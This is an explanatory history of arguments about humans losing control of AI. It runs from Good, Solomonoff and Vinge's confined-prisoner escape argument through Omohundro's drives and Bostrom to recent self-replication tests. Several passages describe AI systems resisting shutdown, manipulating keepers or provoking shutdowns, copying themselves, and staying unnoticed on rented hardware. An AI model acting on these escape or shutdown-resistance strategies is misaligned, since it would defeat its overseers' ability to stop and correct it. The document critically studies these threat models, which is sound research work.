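Geoffrey Hinton later revived the alien comparison. In an interview with Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, Hinton, who had just left Google after decades of work on artificial intelligence, said that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realised it because they spoke such good English. Unlike Epstein's alien, which announced itself, Hinton's aliens go unnoticed because they seem familiar, which better describes systems that learn from human writing. His comparison is also weakest on this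 point, since real aliens would not have learned almost everything they know from us.

The argument over succession has continued too. According to a Spectator column from 2025 or later, Google co-founder Larry Page attacked Elon Musk as a "speciesist" for wanting the human race to continue instead of giving way to cleverer machines. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered machines that learn by trial and error, said in a 2025 interview that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. The servant is now the most common comparison. The same column describes an arms race among AI companies for the latest "agent", the word Mitchell used.

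In August 2025, Hinton reversed the family comparison. He told a conference in Las Vegas that the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby, and that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. In Moravec's version people are the parents and must eventually let go, while in Hinton's they are the baby and are safe only if the machine wants to look after them. Evolution gave human mothers that instinct over millions of years, and engineers would have to find another way to produce it.

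## Did escape require copying, or only greater intelligence?

Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby depends on a difference in intelligence and would apply equally well to a single machine. Epstein's machine mind escaped control because it had copies all over the Net. People who wrote about runaway machines often confused the danger of a program too widespread to remove with that of a machine too intelligent to control, but either can occur without the other.

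The Morris worm had no intelligence. Its author lost control of it because it was running on too many computers at once, although anyone at an infected computer could have switched that machine off.

Suppose a finance ministry keeps one machine in a locked room, with no network connection, and asks it for advice on taxes and interest rates. The advice works better than anything the ministry's economists produce, and after ten years nobody there can follow the reasoning behind it. The machine has never copied itself, and the ministers know where it is and how to cut its power. But they have no plan of their own to fall back on, and they can't tell whether the next recommendation serves the country or something else.

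The remedies differ too. NASA's team proposed a limit on the number of copies for its lunar factories, but such a limit would do nothing to control the ministry's machine. Studying motives would not help a worm's victims either.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument that escape required only greater intelligence in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

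He also expected little warning, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a "critical size". People might then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile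 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition is odd because it makes people rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. They could trust its answer only if the machine were docile, and in that case they would hardly need the answer.

An intelligence explosion does not require copying. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, in which case there would be only one machine throughout. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had written that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. He imagined an American and a Soviet machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join together, which he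 offered as a possible route to world government.

Good's argument is weakest in its claim of an "explosion". His definition implies that the machine can design a better one, but not that the improvements will come faster and faster. If the first improvement takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of improvements will take less than twenty years. But if the problems get harder as fast as the machines get cleverer, each improvement will take ten years and there will be no explosion. Good thought that once somebody could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence, but he gave no calculation to support this. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, though he had thought it more likely than not that someone would.

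### Solomonoff's ten thousand duplicates

Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked on the theory of machine learning, treated copying as a way to get more intelligence. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would cost very little, because its owners could transfer the first machine's memory to it. Once a machine had roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science, he thought it shouldn't take much more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, which together would have about the capacity of the entire computer science community.

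These artificial researchers would help to make computers cheaper, so that the same money would buy still more of them. Solomonoff described the process with two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, including the machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new machines. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and each dollar adds more as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that the price of computing would halve every four years if the community stayed at its original size.

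Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985, would cost $100 million forty years later. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, R would be 0.1, and the community's capacity, c, would reach infinity in about 11 years. He knew this was impossible and that the equations must fail before that point, but he thought it very likely that c would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

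Most of this growth comes from the feedback. If the machines did nothing to make computing cheaper, a hundredfold increase would take about 30 years at the same spending. Solomonoff also assumed that ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. If they only doubled the speed of progress, the increase would take about 20 years.

In this account, nobody loses control, because the owners pay for every copy and know where each one is. Solomonoff worried instead that people might have to absorb a century of new technology in one year.

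After finishing the essay, he reconsidered the number of machines. Scientists can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. He therefore expected a single large machine to be much more productive than many separate ones with the same total capacity. Copying a trained mind might be the cheapest way to get more intelligence at first, but not necessarily the best way later.

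### Vinge against confinement

Vinge, whose Mailman had spread unnoticed through a network, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a machine could also escape from a single locked room. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored that March. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working there. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine like Good's would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are tools of rabbits.

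Drexler had proposed that people could use such machines safely by confining them or building rules into them, and then examining their results. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would, as a side effect, set the prisoner free. The argument has seven premises, three of them unstated.

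1. People will build a machine more intelligent than themselves, because anyone who refuses will fall behind rivals who don't.
2. They will want to use its results, so it must have some way to communicate with its keepers.
3. It will think much faster than they do.
4. It will want to be free. (Unstated.)
5. Given enough time, it can find advice that is useful to the keepers and also leads to its release.
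6. The keepers will follow the advice. (Unstated.)
7. They will not stop the machine first. (Unstated.)

Vinge also argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This may be true of some rules, but safety doesn't always put a product at a disadvantage. For example, nobody would buy a lift without brakes. Vinge's argument is stronger when a dangerous machine would mainly harm people other than its buyer.

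### Would speed be enough?

A ratio of a million to one gives the machine an enormous amount of time.

| Time for the keepers | Time for the machine |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

Vinge's prisoner needs only years, which would pass in a few minutes outside.

Good had also expected a speed advantage of about a million times, but he was comparing computer components with neurons. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need a vast number of components working at the same time, as a brain does. If its components ran a million times faster than neurons but only a millionth as many worked at once, it would do no more per second than a brain. Vinge offered his own figure only as an illustration.

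Vinge himself gave a good reason to doubt that speed alone brings insight. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. His prisoner is only weakly superhuman, and he thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Even so, the prisoner starts with human abilities, and people often solve hard problems by thinking about them longer.

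The confined machine would lack information much more than time. If a keeper takes 30 seconds to answer a question, the machine waits the equivalent of almost a year for that one answer. It can learn about its keepers only as fast as they reveal themselves. A machine that already knew a lot about people would be less limited by this, so what the keepers tell it beforehand matters as much as how fast it runs.

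The premise that keepers will follow the machine's advice is plausible. Ignoring the advice would keep them safe from it, but they would then have no reason to run the machine. They could use only answers they can check, such as the factors of a very large number, which anyone can multiply together. But as with Mitchell's software agents, a clever machine's most valuable work is often the hardest to check. Solomonoff wrote that people would be foolish to use any new technology that the machines could not explain to them. Following that rule would mean giving up many of the benefits people had built the machines to provide.

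Checking that an answer is true may not be enough either. Solomonoff noted that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. There may be several forecasts that would each come true if published, including one in which many people are hurt and one in which nobody is. Whoever chooses between them is making a decision about people's lives. Solomonoff suggested giving the machine ethical guidelines for such cases or leaving the choice to a person.

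The argument is weakest in explaining why the keepers could not stop the machine. Its speed is an advantage only while it is running. The keepers could run it for one second, giving it the equivalent of 11.6 days to work on a question, then pause it and spend a month studying the answer, during which it could not think.

Confining the machine might put its keepers at a great disadvantage against other people. Vinge, like Moravec, thought that anyone who held back would let somebody else get there first. A rival who let the machine run all day would get more out of it than one who paused it after every second. But this argument, like Moravec's against stopping, applies only where rivals have not agreed to the same precautions, so it does not show that confinement is intrinsically impractical.

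### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collects comments from the 13 who did, along with Vinge's replies. The commenters wrote mainly about how fast machines would improve and whether people could understand them. They said little about confinement, but several of their points apply to it.

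Nick Bostrom questioned the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would revolt to pursue some worthier purpose. He thought it would keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, and could consistently devote itself to making as many park benches as possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that great intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Both comments weaken the comparison with a prisoner, who already wants to be free. They don't remove the danger, since a machine devoted to making park benches might have a reason to escape if confinement limited how many it could make.

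Hanson thought that gains in intelligence would not necessarily speed up further gains. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones become harder to find. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades, yet chips had kept improving at much the same rate. These trends are evidence against Solomonoff's second equation as well as Good's explosion. However, people still did most of the design in that period, and in Solomonoff's model growth becomes rapid only when machines greatly increase the number of researchers.

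Max More, a philosopher who generally welcomed the prospect of superintelligence, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and rejected two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. More replied that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that the scientists who study the mind have not used it to make themselves much smarter. The second was that superintelligence would change everything within weeks of its arrival. More argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations.

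A simple calculation supports More's second objection. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can speed up. A machine that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in under five minutes, but the experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would be only about ten times faster.

More also thought that a few superfast minds would change the world little, while millions working together would bring impressively rapid improvements. On this view, the number of copies greatly affects what machines can accomplish. It has less effect on whether people can keep one confined, because a machine that needs other people's cooperation could get it by being useful, as Vinge's confined machine is.

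In his replies, Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it. His answer to More was mostly about how progress might stop before machines reached human level. He called one possibility "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under this rule, the effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If increasing hardware power from a thousand units to a million doubled the software's effectiveness, doubling it again would take a trillion units. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

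He conceded more to Hanson on whether people could understand a superhuman mind. He still suspected that they could not, but he had come to think it plausible that its conscious part would be much like a human's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. Keepers could talk to such a mind easily enough, but they might still be unable to check its intuitions, so its advice would be no safer to follow.

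During the open discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two claims in a message to the mailing list. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He did not include a loss of human control in either claim. Hanson gave up on getting a focused debate. In a message quoted in Lorrey (1998), he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

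Vinge gave his strongest answer to why people would not just stop in a reply to another commentator, Anders Sandberg. He imagined two states racing to build a superhuman intelligence for military use, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They would spy on each other, and both would take very big risks in the final hours of the race. He thought this might be an extinction event. The scenario doesn't require machines that copy themselves or want to be free, because the people in charge have decided that waiting is too dangerous.

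Greater intelligence might be enough for a machine to escape confinement, but it would also need machines that could build more machines to do without people permanently. Gregory Benford, who had written the self-copying code at Livermore, commented that people or machines who raced ahead of everyone else would still need physical necessities and would depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That would take something like the factory that NASA's team had designed for the Moon.

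## How did these ideas reach later arguments about losing control of AI?

The 13 people who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998 were unusual in discussing it. Most AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s ignored the idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and few argued against it. When Luke Muehlhauser published his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a reader complained that it left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, and the reader answered that nobody rebuts a hypothesis until it becomes popular. That is probably right, so evidence of why researchers ignored the danger has to come mostly from arguments about other things.

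### Why most researchers paid little attention

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, was one critic of AI who did address the question. In a sceptical 1987 paper on the field's limits, he conceded that if anyone could build an artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might well lead quickly to superintelligences that made discoveries and carried out plans at overwhelming speed. He expected this to change economics, society and history, because humans had always had a near-monopoly on higher intelligence. Schwartz had doubts about whether machines could reach human level, but he accepted the step from there to superhuman intelligence, which Max More would dispute in 1998.

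John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied to other parts of the paper in his *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which do not mention superintelligence. Schwartz thought programs were weak mainly because they had too many possibilities to search, and he thought researchers should look for sharply defined mathematical problems to solve. McCarthy thought the main obstacle was common sense, since nobody knew how to write down what a person knows about ordinary physical objects. Researchers who still disagreed about why robots failed at simple physical tasks had little reason to spend time on what a machine might do once it could outwit people.

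Vinge did not blame critics of machine intelligence, and he expected them to "have good press" for a while yet. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine until computers were as powerful as a brain, and that even then, writing the software would involve many false starts.

By 1999 the public was more interested in intelligent machines than the AI profession was. Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld had published books on the subject within a few months of each other when, on 6 March, more than 300 people filled an auditorium at Indiana University for a symposium subtitled "The End of Humanity?". In *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, his Los Angeles Times report on the symposium, Gary Chapman recalled that the Defense Department had funded AI lavishly in the 1980s and that nearly all the companies that grew out of that research had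 since disappeared.

Chapman thought the philosopher John Searle had a devastating answer to such books. Searle argued that brains work with meanings, while computers only follow instructions in sequence. If he is right, a computer will never understand anything, but people could still lose control of it, as happened with the Morris worm.

Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, had a better objection. He asked whether superintelligent machines would grow, spring up or be "built by companies". He said companies wanted machines for narrow jobs, such as a robot arm for a factory, and almost nobody was asking for general intelligence. This was a fair description of the market in 1999, but it didn't show that the market would stay that way. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on extreme risks from AI, describes how developers later found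 that one large language model could do many different tasks, which made general-purpose systems worth selling.

Kling was concerned about control, and he complained that the books left out people's dependence on "dumb" systems. His example was the year 2000 problem, the fear that old programs would fail because they stored only the last two digits of the year. NASA's team had worried about the same kind of dependence when it asked whether anyone could unplug the computers behind the American pension system.

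### Early work on safeguards

A few people worked on how to make machines safe. In 1982, I. J. Good suggested that a machine might work out a theory of ethics from many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical. He also considered building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics. The second plan has the same flaw as his 1965 remark about a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, because both rely on the machine to cooperate before anyone knows how to control it.

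*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), by the Australian computing consultant Roger Clarke, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments in engineering. Clarke asked whether rules like the Three Laws could reliably control a real machine, and concluded that they could not. One difficulty is that a robot can break a rule without knowing it. In one story, somebody tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knowingly harmed anyone.

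Clarke also noticed that the Three Laws don't cover robots that build other robots. He proposed a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to help design or make any robot whose actions are not subject to the laws. This would address the NASA team's worry that a factory might fail to pass its safeguards on to its copies. But it works only while the parent robot obeys it and can tell whether its offspring will obey the laws too. Von Neumann had raised the same difficulty about machines that check one another.

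Asimov's stories are weak evidence for Clarke's conclusion, because Asimov needed the laws to go wrong. Clarke quotes him as relieved that the laws' wording always left room for a new plot. The individual failures are more persuasive, because a reader can check each one without relying on the plot.

Daniel Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, went further in their 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* and wrote rules that a computer could apply. They were concerned with "softbots", or software robots, such as one told to bring disk use below 90 per cent that does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They defined two kinds of constraint on a plan, which is a series of actions chosen to reach a goal.

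- *Dont-disturb* protects a condition throughout the plan. If the condition is true at the start, no action may make it false, even for a moment. This overrides the user's orders.
- *Restore* requires only that the condition be true again at the end, as when an agent compresses a file again after reading it. The user's orders override this one.

Suppose the softbot must not disturb the condition that every file is either on disk or backed up on tape. It considers deleting a research paper that nobody has backed up. The planning program checks each new action's effects against every constraint, finds the conflict, and tries four responses.

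1. *Disavow*: check whether the supposed damage already existed at the start. It did not, because the file is still there.
2. *Confront*: arrange things so that the action will not have the harmful effect. This works only when the effect depends on circumstances, and deleting a file always removes it.
3. *Evade*: make the effect harmless. The softbot can copy the paper to tape first.
4. *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

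Checking a new action is quick because the time grows only with the number of its effects times the length of the constraint. The method also seems to resolve the NASA team's question about the off switch. If "the switch works" is a condition the agent must not disturb, it will never choose a plan that disables the switch.

Weld and Etzioni stated openly that the guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about its surroundings, it must be the only cause of change, and every action must have exactly the effects it predicts. The machine Good described in 1970 would break the second assumption, because it leaves the switch alone and acts through other people, persuading them to appoint friendly operators. A machine that could rewrite its own planner could escape the guarantee without exploiting any of these assumptions. Weld and Etzioni ended with a list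 of open questions and considered weakening these assumptions the most important.

### From Vinge and Drexler to a movement

The people who later made loss of control a research subject mostly came from outside university AI departments. In 1970, Good called for an association to study the consequences of ultraintelligent machines. The first organization like it was the Extropy Institute, which enthusiasts for life extension, space travel and other radical technologies founded in 1991. The Extropians' mailing list started the same year.

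The best evidence of influence is *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message posted to that list in September 1998. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. He wrote that when he read a sentence on page 47 about a point beyond which the world would "pass beyond our understanding", he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay on the subject.

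Yudkowsky's testimony proves that Vinge influenced him, but the sentence comes from Vinge's comments on the difficulty of writing about minds greater than our own and has nothing to do with the Mailman or programs that copy themselves. Kelly's Net veterans, who also credited Vinge, had taken ideas about privacy and identity from the novella. The message also does not show that Yudkowsky knew Minsky's argument about misread goals, which had appeared in a different edition.

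In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had previously assumed superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. In 1998 he continued to think they would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", perhaps just for efficiency. He still wanted them to arrive, and wrote that his commitment hardly depended on whether the risk was near zero or 90 per cent.

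Robin Hanson encountered these ideas through Drexler. Hanson moved to California in 1984 and met Drexler among people interested in Xanadu, an early project for linking documents by computer. Drexler showed him a draft of *Engines of Creation*, which warned separately about replicators and AI. Hanson joined the Extropians' list in 1991 and organised the debate about Vinge's essay in 1998. He did not adopt the whole argument, and still expects slower, more gradual change than Yudkowsky does.

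Nick Bostrom, then a Swedish philosophy student, joined the list in 1995 and learned about AI and mind uploading there. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also owed something to Drexler's circle. Two supporters discussed the idea with Yudkowsky in May 2000 at a gathering hosted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and the Singularity Institute opened that July. According to Burden, its original mission was to build advanced AI safely, and it concentrated on the dangers only later.

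The list's posts from 1991 to 1995 would be the most useful evidence, but they remain unavailable, so nobody outside the list can tell whether its members discussed NASA's lunar factory or Epstein's interview when it appeared. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that subscribers had agreed to keep posts private until 1998. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in a public archive, and Muehlhauser admitted that he had probably got the year wrong.

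### Joy's common danger

The idea of self-replication reached its largest audience in April 2000, when Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay warning about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, one of the systems that the Morris worm attacked. He had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and spoken at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference in 1989. In the essay, he traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998.

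*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* called self-replication the "dangerous amplifying factor" shared by the three technologies. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a tiny robot might make many copies of itself. Joy also thought individuals and small groups could cause accidents with these technologies, because they would need only knowledge, not large factories or rare materials. Nuclear weapons were easier to contain because they could not copy themselves and did require such factories and materials.

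Joy's grouping fits some of the three technologies better than others. Living organisms already find their own food and reproduce, so a modified one could spread. A robot would still need a way to get parts, a problem von Neumann left out, and knowledge alone would not build NASA's factory. Software fits Joy's description much better than robots do, since one graduate student had released a program that spread across the Internet overnight.

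The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that critics had seized on a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The passage, which Joy had found in Kurzweil's book, describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. That danger doesn't require self-replication, so Joy's essay contained two different accounts of how people might lose control. A chapter of *The Invisible Future* written in reply to Joy defended him against the charge of being a Luddite and took his main question to be whether people could still change direction.

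Joy wanted people to give up some kinds of research altogether. The Singularity Institute, founded three months later, instead set out to build the kind of machine he feared.

### The argument rebuilt from goals

In November 2007, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave a new reason to expect machines to protect and copy themselves in *The Basic AI Drives*. He defined drives as tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". They come from having any kind of goal. As an example, Omohundro (2008) wrote that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

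Steve Omohundro argued that a robot that chooses whatever it expects to win the most chess will prefer plans that keep it running, because it understands that it cannot win games while switched off. Copies of itself on other computers protect those plans against the loss of any one machine. He presented the argument at a conference where, according to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the previous speaker had discussed military robots and joked that the audience might have preferred chess machines.

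Real chess programs in 2008 pursued a goal without doing any of this, because they evaluated only moves on the board. The argument applies only to a machine that has information about switches, computers and people, and can act on it. The machine's goal also has to extend into the future. If a robot's only goal is to win the current game, what happens to it afterwards doesn't affect that goal.

Epstein was writing his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test* at almost the same time, in late 2007. The collection includes a chapter by Kurzweil, and the introduction cites his forecast of machine intelligence by the late 2020s. Epstein and Omohundro both predicted a machine that copies itself onto other people's computers, but Epstein still explained this as imitation of its makers' evolution. That analogy has a gap, because a newly designed program has no ancestors. Omohundro's explanation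 closes the gap by relying on the program's task instead.

Bostrom extended the argument in papers and then in *Superintelligence* (2014). His idea of *instrumental convergence* builds on Omohundro's drives, and his *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If that is true, a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder, contrary to what Yudkowsky had assumed in the 1990s. Bostrom's park bench example from the 1998 debate became the paperclip example, in which a machine turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips.

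| | Epstein | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the machine protects itself | It values its existence, as its makers do | It cannot reach its goal if it is off | The same holds for nearly any goal |
| Why it makes copies | It imitates evolution | Copies make it harder to stop | Copies are one useful resource among many |
| Whether the copies change | They mutate | It resists changes to its goals | It resists changes to its goals |
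| Where the danger starts | The machine spreads | Nobody counteracted its drives | Somebody specified the goal badly |

Evolution by mutation mostly dropped out because, under the new argument, a machine with a goal has a reason to make accurate copies of itself. An altered copy might pursue something else. Such a machine would therefore favour safeguards like the checksums that engineers wanted to put in Tipler's probes. This holds only for machines that can check their copies, and competition between different machines could still favour some over others. Bostrom himself wrote about the evolutionary future of intelligent life in 2004.

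Later arguments focused on the machine's goals instead. Burden explains why Bostrom thought the paperclip machine would still be unsafe if it were told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, and more resources always make it slightly more certain, so it keeps counting. Minsky had warned in 1984 that a slight accident in a powerful machine's goals could be enough, and this example shows a mechanism that he left out.

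Shutting a machine down also became a problem about its goals. In work that Burden summarises, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how much value a machine should place on being shut down. A machine that expects to score 10 points by doing its job will try to prevent a shutdown worth 2 points, and will try to provoke one worth 20, perhaps by frightening its owners. Setting the value at exactly 10 does not help, because the machine could take a gamble with a one in ten chance of scoring 100 and otherwise nothing, then force a shutdown whenever it lost. That would earn it 19 points on average.

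After NASA's team had asked whether a machine could discover and defeat its switch, this work examined whether it would choose to. The result assumes that the machine always picks the option with the highest expected score. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously behave that way, so an intelligent machine might not either.

Martin Rees, later president of the Royal Society, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden considers Rees's skepticism reasonable for the time, because no formal framework or observations supported the early ideas.

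### Resemblance without influence

Resemblance alone is poor evidence that one writer influenced another. Muehlhauser's timeline runs to 1993, and he was looking for early ideas about the danger, but it omits both the NASA study and Farmer and Belin's paper. He wrote in the discussion below *AI Risk & Opportunity* that he had hoped to find a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but had found none. The NASA team's list of what a machine would need to defeat its own switch might have been such an idea.

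The NASA study's successors were people designing physical replicators, such as Freitas, Merkle and Ellery. Similarities between the study and later work on AI may have come from common sources. The NASA team cited Good's 1965 paper, which the later writers on AI also used. Both groups also drew on von Neumann. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1949 lecture in which he said that above a critical size, the building of machines by machines could become "explosive", with each producing others more complex than itself. He treated copying and improvement as a single process, but the engineers went on to develop the idea of copying and Good the idea of improvement.

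Epstein left the least trace in later work. His interview came too late for a timeline that ends in 1993, and Burden's section on early ideas goes from Turing and Good to Vinge and Kurzweil without mentioning him. There is no sign that Omohundro or Bostrom drew on the interview. The later citation is in Elon University's predictions database, where Janna Quitney Anderson filed his prediction of a machine mind under the topic "Getting, Sharing Information". His story of the altered commercial clone has a separate entry. Anderson was cataloguing forecasts rather than developing an argument about AI, so Epstein seems to have been early to express an idea that reached later researchers by other routes.

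### Replication becomes something to test

The idea entered company practice in March 2023, when OpenAI published a safety report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. It explained the concern in Omohundro's terms, saying that power is useful for achieving most goals. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had written a mathematical paper with Yudkowsky ten years earlier. That paper documents contact between the two groups but does not prove where the idea for the test came from.

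Developers and governments soon addressed replication in their rules. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks of powerful general-purpose AI. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing that March proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their proposal resembles Clarke's Procreation Law, but it leaves the decision to people rather than relying on the machine to obey.

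OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined autonomous replication and adaptation as including the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources". That phrase covers most of Epstein's prediction, but not mutation. But the framework made replication a subject for further research, while it placed AI that improves itself among the dangers OpenAI would track most closely. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for replication into a checkpoint for further testing and set a new threshold for AI that can do AI research. Both companies had come to treat self-improvement, Good's route to losing control, as more urgent than replication, which was Epstein's.

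Britain's AI Security Institute published a more detailed set of tests in April 2025. The tests divide replication into obtaining computers and money, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up a working copy, and keeping it running. The testers tell the model what to do, so the tests measure whether it can copy itself. Testing whether it would choose to do so, as Epstein and Omohundro both expected, requires a different experiment.

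## Which parts of the predictions have come true?

Epstein's story of the commercial clone has come closer to happening than anything else he predicted. He thought the trouble would start when somebody got a legitimate copy and adapted it slightly. Several companies now publish the weights of their AI models, and anyone can download these *open-weight* models, train them further and run them on a private or rented computer. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a slight adaptation can matter a great deal, because further training can remove a model's safety training.

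Epstein was less accurate in expecting copies to spread because they were worth selling. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them private because they are commercially valuable, and sell access instead. Customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the model. The copies in general circulation are of open-weight models, which their makers gave away. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models did about as well on computer-security tasks as closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

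In the interview, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, the step after the alteration was "zoom, off it goes". For that to happen, the copy would have to find computers big enough to run it.

### Could a million copies go unnoticed?

Networks have become far more than ten times faster since 1995, but AI models are large. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 119 gigabytes. One copy would have taken nearly six hours to send on the fastest NSFNET backbone. On the line Epstein imagined, ten times faster, it would take about 35 minutes, and a million copies sent one after another would take 67 years.

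Hardware is a tighter limit than bandwidth. This model needs two high-end AI processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, needs only one, at $1 to $2 an hour. A million copies of the smaller model would occupy processors that rent for $1 million to $2 million an hour in total, and the owners would presumably notice the loss. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers on the Internet have suitable processors, but they expect the fraction to grow.

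A few copies could go unnoticed more easily. AI companies routinely move files of this size and start up new models, so an unauthorised copy might look like ordinary work. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would pass a million in 20 hours, but only if the copies could break into a million suitable machines.

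### Can a model copy itself when told to?

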